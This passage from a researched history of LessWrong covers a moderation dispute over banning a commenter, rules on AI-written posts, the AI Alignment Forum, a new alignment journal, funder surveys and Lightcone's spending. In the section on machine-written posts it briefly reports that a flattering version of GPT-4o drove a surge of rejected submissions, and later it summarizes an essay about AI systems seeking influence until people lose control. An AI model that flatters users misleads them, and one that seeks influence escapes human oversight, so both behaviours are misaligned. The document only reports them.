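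Habryka justified a severe penalty with an argument from the economics of crime. If an offence is worth G to the offender, and the chance of catching them is p, a penalty C deters them only if p × C is greater than G. If moderators catch one offence in five, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain. He thought veiled aggression needed a harsher response than open insults because it is harder to prove. But it is harder to prove because the evidence is ambiguous, which also makes it easier to punish someone who meant no harm.

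Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts for the site, published the most detailed reply, *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, on 30 May 2026. He argued that Habryka's examples left out whether the criticisms were correct. In one example, the author had claimed that his explanation of yeast would enable readers to make cider, and Achmiz cited instructions warning that simple methods give poor results. If Achmiz was right, the author's frustration was no reason to silence him.

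Davis also examined Habryka's claim that Achmiz had discouraged many of the site's best authors, including Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and remembered no personal experience with him, though he later deferred to Habryka's memory of a conversation in about 2019. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his feelings about Achmiz went from negative to positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Benjamin Hoffman, who wrote the yeast post, denied in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* that Achmiz was a major reason he had left, but he also called Achmiz annoying and saw little value in his best comments. Davis did find several authors who disliked Achmiz's comments, including Sabien, who had withheld a post because of him.

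Habryka answered that he would have made the same decision even if no prominent authors had complained. Davis objected that if Achmiz was doing so much damage, one should expect to find complaints. This is a strong point, although people who stay silent leave little evidence. One person who disagreed with Davis recalled caring about some threads involving Achmiz but hardly daring to comment on them.

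Davis thought author bans were enough. Authors with 50 karma could ban Achmiz from posts on their personal pages, and those with 2,000 could also ban him from their posts on the front page. Eight authors had banned him. Habryka replied, in effect, that the bans had not ended the conflict, because Achmiz kept arguing that authors who used them deserved criticism. Davis considered these comments reasonable, arguing that people should be able to debate a site's features and correct what others write about them.

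He also used the 2017 overview to argue against the ban. Habryka had revived LessWrong to give the community a single conversation, but he now said he was comfortable ruling with few checks because people could go elsewhere. The more LessWrong succeeded as the community's common forum, the more a ban would harm the person it excluded. Habryka had considered appointing independent judges but decided that good ones would be expensive and would care less about the outcome than he did. His critics can still complain to him, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him.

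Davis showed that Habryka's evidence about other authors was unreliable. He was less convincing about what else the moderators should have done, since over eight years they had already tried warnings, a comment limit and author bans. The 2017 plan had no remedy for a productive member who understood the moderators' view of good discussion and rejected it. Arnold had called most of Achmiz's comments "pretty reasonable and good".

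### Machine-written posts

The team had planned for trolls and beginners, but not for people using AI to write plausible essays in seconds. Habryka's fundraising post for Lightcone Infrastructure showed a jump in rejected posts in March 2025, which he attributed to an unusually flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chatbots also recommended LessWrong to hundreds or thousands of people a day, so moderators had to look for promising newcomers among the machine-written posts.

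A new moderation interface, modelled on a fast email program, cut the time needed to process each submission by about 40 per cent. But new content had more than tripled, and three times as many submissions at that speed still mean about 80 per cent more work. The team therefore also relied on software that detects AI-written text.

In March 2025 the team published its first rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. First-time writers could not submit any AI-written text. Established users could use AI for help if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. The policy made an exception for AI agents, which could post without a human partner if they had information that was not widely known and good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's future.

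Early in 2026 the team replaced most of these rules but kept the section on agents. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the team admitted that moderators had enforced the old policy fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones. Authors now have to put any text that an AI wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block that names the model. They can still use AI for research and light editing without a label. The detection software rejects posts with too much unlabelled AI text, even from approved users, and the team said it would make the software stricter.

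The rules are based on the idea that a post is a kind of testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about something, the author should not have to answer that a chatbot wrote the sentence. One moderator was more concerned about readers' attention. Publishing a sentence implies that it is worth reading, and this moderator wanted AI text to look like a quotation so that nobody would mistake it for the author's own.

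Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He dictates a draft, has an AI rewrite it in his style and then edits the result. The moderators told him that the posts were fine and had scored zero in their software. He suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it themselves. A moderator answered that even users with high karma had too often misjudged their own AI-assisted prose. Karma was therefore a poor guide to this kind of judgment, although in 2017 the team had wanted to give members more power as they earned it.

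In *A letter to the Editor*, Richard, a newcomer, accepted that moderators should reject blatant machine writing but asked them to make an exception for informative posts, because he wanted "quality control, not a purity test". His approach would save some good essays, but moderators would have to read every doubtful submission closely, and they had turned to software because they lacked the time to do that. The EA Forum's moderators found that authors did not reliably disclose AI use, and in July 2026 they decided to try a milder method, labelling posts automatically according to a detector's score.

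## LessWrong as a venue for alignment research, and how the results were judged

Nobody seems to have assessed the 2017 plan point by point, and no general retrospective on LessWrong seems to have appeared in late 2026. The fullest accounts of the results are two fundraising posts that Habryka wrote for Lightcone in 2024 and 2025. He needed about $3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025, so he had good reason to present LessWrong as a success, but he expresses doubts in both posts, and some of his figures support his critics' arguments.

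### Growth

In 2024 Habryka reported that activity on LessWrong was 4 to 5 times its 2017 level and about twice the old site's peak. Since the relaunch, people had written around 30,000 posts and 100,000 comments. Many measures of activity had peaked in 2023, after ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* brought a wave of visitors.

A year later he reported almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65 per cent more sessions and page views. Other figures in the two posts suggest slower growth. He put the yearly audience at around 3 million users and 20 million views in 2024, and at 4.2 million users and 22 million views in 2025, a rise of 40 per cent in users and 10 per cent in views. The 2024 figures were rough, given to estimate what advertising might earn, which may explain the discrepancy.

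Habryka called traffic a useful "sign of life" but did not think it came close to proving a large positive impact. He thought the important questions were whether LessWrong influenced major decisions and whether it made people think more clearly.

Nate Soares of MIRI had predicted that the relaunch would fail. He later wrote that the results had looked ambiguous for a year or two but that he had been "just completely wrong". One reader replied that LessWrong had become an AI alignment forum, which was something new and not a revival, and that it had probably survived because the alignment field grew. The reader saw little recent progress in the study of rationality. Another participant agreed that work on rationality felt stagnant, but pointed out that many core contributors to the old site had returned and now wrote mostly about AI because they considered it urgent.

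Others in the discussion credited the revival to full-time staff. Competent people had tried to save the old site, but only as a side project. This explanation fits Habryka's 2017 diagnosis but doesn't rule out the other one, because the staff arrived just as people in a growing field needed somewhere to talk.

### The AI Alignment Forum

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Since about 2015 some of them had used a separate site, the Agent Foundations Forum, for highly technical discussion. The site was difficult to maintain, hard for newcomers to join and devoted to a single approach. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018), the LessWrong team introduced a replacement that would cover the whole field.

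Researchers wanted a semi-private place to talk, but the team also valued how open discussion on LessWrong had drawn in new people. It tried to provide both by linking the Alignment Forum to LessWrong. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. Only members can post directly on the Forum, so specialists can talk mainly to each other. But a member can promote a good post or comment from LessWrong, and its author can then join the Forum's discussion of it.

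The Forum had only 50 to 100 full members in 2018, and the team gave the same range in 2021. Its user guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, says that even doing great alignment work professionally does not guarantee membership, because members also choose which outside work to promote. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit work to the Forum for review.

One researcher asked the team to publish clearer criteria and warned that the Forum could look like an old boys' club. Another was admitted, had to ask why, and was told that the team had gone through old applications before an event. The team usually admitted people who had written good comments on LessWrong, whose alignment work it already knew and liked, or who had attended certain events. The last two routes favour people with connections. Anyone can write comments, but they only help if a member notices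 them.

Researchers used the Forum. In 2018 a group of 34 beta testers predicted that together they would write about one post and three comments a day. By the Forum's third anniversary, several hundred people had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or nearly two posts and eight comments a day. The comparison is loose because the totals include many people who had not made a prediction.

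### From 200 hours to 20

*Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) lists making it easier for new people to start technical research as one of the core goals. The team arranged for researchers to write introductory sequences, including *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI and *Value Learning* by Rohin Shah, who later joined DeepMind.

Habryka believes this largely worked. In 2017, he wrote, learning enough from public writing to contribute to the field was basically impossible, or took more than 200 hours. People depended on conversations with a few researchers, mainly at MIRI and around Paul Christiano, who was developing his own approach to alignment. By 2020, according to Habryka, many people could viably enter the field by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best material on LessWrong. He quoted Shah, who judged that the Forum had improved the field's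 teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

Habryka did not explain where his hour figures came from, and they may refer to different achievements, since someone can find a way into a field long before they can contribute to it. Shah's scores support the claim that the materials improved, but 3 out of 10 is still a low score, and he wrote some of the materials himself.

Individual readers' accounts are more informative. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, wrote that Alex Zhu's 2018 guide to Christiano's research was the first thing that made him feel he understood all of it, and that it helped lead him to work on that research. Another reader found the Forum's guide in late 2021 and started with *Embedded Agency* because it was listed first. They found it a confusing introduction and didn't realise there was anything important beyond the four recommended sequences. A later commenter complained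 that the list still had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The Forum almost certainly made the field easier to enter, but these accounts can't confirm a tenfold saving in time.

### What a forum can publish

Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) describes how people might gradually lose control of the future as AI systems get better at pursuing easily measured goals and some begin to seek influence. It reports no experiment. Christiano had his own blog on alignment but published the essay only on the Alignment Forum, where it became one of the most popular posts.

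Habryka used Christiano's essay as evidence that a thoughtful audience draws out writing that would not otherwise exist. He thought the vast majority of this kind of work would have gone unpublished without the Forum. The essay doesn't support a claim that strong, because Christiano could have put it on his blog. It is better evidence that Christiano wanted this particular audience. Zhu's guide shows more clearly what the audience could add. Zhu might have studied Christiano's ideas anyway, but because he published what he learned, Yudkowsky could read it and reply publicly.

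Speed also matters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, had tried to write about these subjects as an academic philosopher. He found that he got quick feedback on LessWrong, while a paper took ten times as long to write as a post, then years to get published, and more years to get replies from people he did not already know.

### The case for peer review

When the team launched the Forum, it wrote that two decades earlier it might have put its effort into a journal or a conference. It expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. In 2026 another group of alignment researchers started a journal because they thought this had not happened.

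In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) argued that forums are fast but generally cannot certify quality or give research institutional standing, and that fashion affects which work gets attention. *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026) added that a few pieces on sites like the Alignment Forum get deep scrutiny, but all except the most popular work often lacks expert review. It also said that universities give researchers little credit for writing comments, and that outsiders have trouble telling which results the field considers its best.

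The editors didn't want to send everyone to existing academic venues either. They considered traditional journals slow and unfamiliar with alignment, and thought machine learning conferences had rushed reviewers and overvalued short-term performance gains. They wanted to publish work that deserved more rigorous checking than a blog post gets but was unlikely to suit a conference.

Their main remedy is to pay reviewers. Under one proposed scheme, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. Writing a public summary of the review would earn $300 more. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review a week early would earn:

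$100 + (20 × $20) + $100 = $600

An excellent review two weeks early, with the summary, would earn:

2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + (2 × $100) + $300 = $1,500

The summary would explain a paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers, which a karma score can't do. The editors worried that payment could lead to disputes over the quality of reviews and to editors favouring their friends, and they promised to change or drop the scheme if it went badly.

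A journal would not replace the Forum for essays like Christiano's. *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope* (2026) asks for claims whose significance does not depend on any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors will accept a conceptual argument if it is "precise enough to be wrong", but will reject position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Christiano is on the advisory board, but his "What Failure Looks Like" might not qualify. A reader who asked about very speculative philosophy was told that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal.

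Authors must also post their papers on a recognised preprint server, such as arXiv, before submitting. Preprint servers make papers public and easy to cite but do not review them. The Alignment Forum is not on the journal's list of accepted servers, but the editors plan to advertise submitted papers there and elsewhere so that interested researchers can volunteer to review them.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that submissions opened on 22 October 2026. The journal has started listing work under review on its home page, but it will take longer to find out whether paid reviewers catch mistakes that commenters miss.

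There seems to be no recent count of how much alignment research appears on forums, on preprint servers or at conferences. Habryka wrote that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else, but his claim doesn't establish what share of the field's research is on LessWrong. Researchers still cite LessWrong in formal papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from May 2026, cites Alignment Forum posts from 2020 and 2022, a LessWrong post from 2019 and a Shortform entry written a month before the paper.

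### The Open Philanthropy surveys

The best evidence from outside the team comes from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work that has since become Coefficient Giving. In surveys in 2020 and 2023, it asked people it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks what had helped them. About 200 people responded in 2020 and 350 in 2023.

For 2020, Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how much impact it expected each person's work to have, and compared the results with each programme's cost. LessWrong 2.0 cost $46 per impact point, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, $223 for CEA and the EA Forum together, and $273 for CFAR. Only SPARC, a summer programme for talented teenagers, did better, at $9, but that figure excluded the value of its volunteers' time.

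In the 2023 survey, people chose their four most important influences from a long list. They named 80,000 Hours about 125 times, Yudkowsky's writing 45 times, the rest of LessWrong 40 times and Lightcone's other work 15 times. Habryka divided these counts by his estimates of the budgets and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone, against 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He warned that this was an abuse of the numbers. Open Philanthropy had rounded every count to the nearest 5, and that alone could reverse the order. For example, Lightcone's figure would fall to 6.3 if the true counts were 38 for LessWrong and 13 for Lightcone's other work.

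Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, considered the surveys good evidence that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had greatly affected careers in AI safety. But Rose also saw several limits:

- The people invited had mostly done well out of the influences they were rating. Someone whom LessWrong had put off AI safety would probably not get a survey.
- The surveys asked about harm, but Rose doubted that they measured it well.
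- Important discussions might have happened on another platform if LessWrong had not existed, and might even have gone better there.
- Users write most of a forum's content, so extra money may achieve much less than the average dollar already spent. Rose guessed that returns fell off 3 to 10 times more steeply than for many other grantees, and called this "a very made-up number".

The last point matters most to donors. In 2020 LessWrong was on average about 1.9 times as cost-effective as 80,000 Hours, so a fairly small drop in the value of an additional dollar would erase that lead. The team's own experience supports Rose. By 2021 its interviews with users suggested that difficulty finding collaborators and getting good feedback limited intellectual progress more than anything another website feature could fix. That was one reason the team began to spend on buildings.

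### Influence and possible harm

Habryka wrote in 2024 that LessWrong's ideas had clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He also quoted Matt Clifford, who helped organise the British government's 2023 AI safety summit. Clifford had noticed that people in China discussed AI risks in almost the same categories as a LessWrong or EA Forum post, though he didn't know how much the forums had caused this. Habryka also listed subjects the site had taken up early, including deep learning, cryptocurrency and the COVID pandemic. The list is impressive, but it leaves out the subjects that came to nothing, so readers can't use it to judge how good LessWrong's judgment was.

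Kokotajlo, who donated $10,000 with his wife and praised Lightcone's honesty, worried that its influence could also do harm because of who had become the public face of AI risk. He wrote that if politicians take it less seriously because they associate it with "nerdy weirdos" instead of esteemed professors, that could outweigh all the good Lightcone has done.

Habryka believed in 2024 that Lightcone was responsible for a substantial fraction of the good the AI safety field had done. But he also thought the wider community around it had probably done about as much harm as good, and that the overall balance was unclear. He added that Lightcone had substantially reduced the harm. If he was wrong about that, a forum that made the whole community more effective could also have made its mistakes more harmful, and the surveys would have been poor at detecting this.

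Similar doubts had already contributed to the team's decision in 2023 to close a shared office it ran in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. Habryka and Pace were no longer confident that helping this community grow was good for the world. Money was also getting scarcer after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had been one of Lightcone's largest backers.

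Habryka judged intellectual progress mostly by his own reading and the views of researchers he respected. He defined progress as finding short, checkable explanations of things nobody had explained well, or stating known ideas more clearly than before. Many of his testimonials, such as Hubinger's, are about clearer explanations. In 2025 he admitted that the past year had brought little new evidence, and he doubted that it would persuade anyone still unconvinced after the previous decade.

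### Judging Lightcone's spending

Outside opinion is mostly favourable, though much of it comes from people with ties to the project. Nuño Sempere, who in 2021 evaluated several organisations concerned with the long-term future, agreed that the LessWrong community had recovered from its decline. Mowshowitz made Lightcone his top recommendation for donors, but disclosed that he was on CFAR's board, published on LessWrong and had long known everyone involved.

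Another evaluator used invented numbers to explain why Lightcone might be a good choice but not the best one. If there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, and Lightcone makes all of them 20 per cent better, its contribution is worth two points. If well-chosen policy work is worth five, a donor should fund that instead. This conclusion depends on whether the donor can reliably pick the best policy work, and a donor who can't has more reason to fund small improvements to everything.

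Critics mainly questioned what Lightcone did with its money. Mikhail Samin, who advised against donating, accused Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals and argued that running LessWrong cost much less than Lightcone spent. Habryka included this criticism in his 2025 post, and the accounts in the same post partly support the point about cost. Lighthaven, the Berkeley hotel that Lightcone had bought for $16.5 million and renovated for about $6 million, cost $3.6 million to run that year and earned $3.2 million. Lightcone also had to pay $1 million in property interest deferred from 2024. The operating shortfall and the interest together took $1.4 million of the $3.1 million Lightcone used in donations, or 45 per cent. Without the deferred payment, the campus's share would have been 19 per cent.

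A donor who cared only about the website was therefore also paying for much else. Habryka defended this by arguing that the campus and the website support each other. He thought a reader usually needed three or four years of meeting people and talking through the ideas before becoming an active intellectual contributor. In 2024 he expected to need another two or three years to find out whether Lighthaven had improved the writing on LessWrong.

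Others wanted Lightcone to spend less. One commenter calculated that six employees earned about $230,000 on average and suggested halving their pay because the organisation was struggling to survive. A researcher who used LessWrong every day said it was already immensely valuable but feared that new features were making it worse, then became more optimistic after looking at older versions of the site.

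Habryka also told donors that the institutions that had stopped funding Lightcone still considered it cost-effective and had withdrawn for political or institutional reasons. Rose was more cautious, saying that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, stopped funding this area before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to keep supporting Lightcone. Rose did not know what the decision would have been.

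Habryka warned in 2025 that he would probably close Lightcone if it raised less than $1.4 million, though he promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had recorded $1,457,155 towards the $2 million goal, not counting any donations made in other ways.
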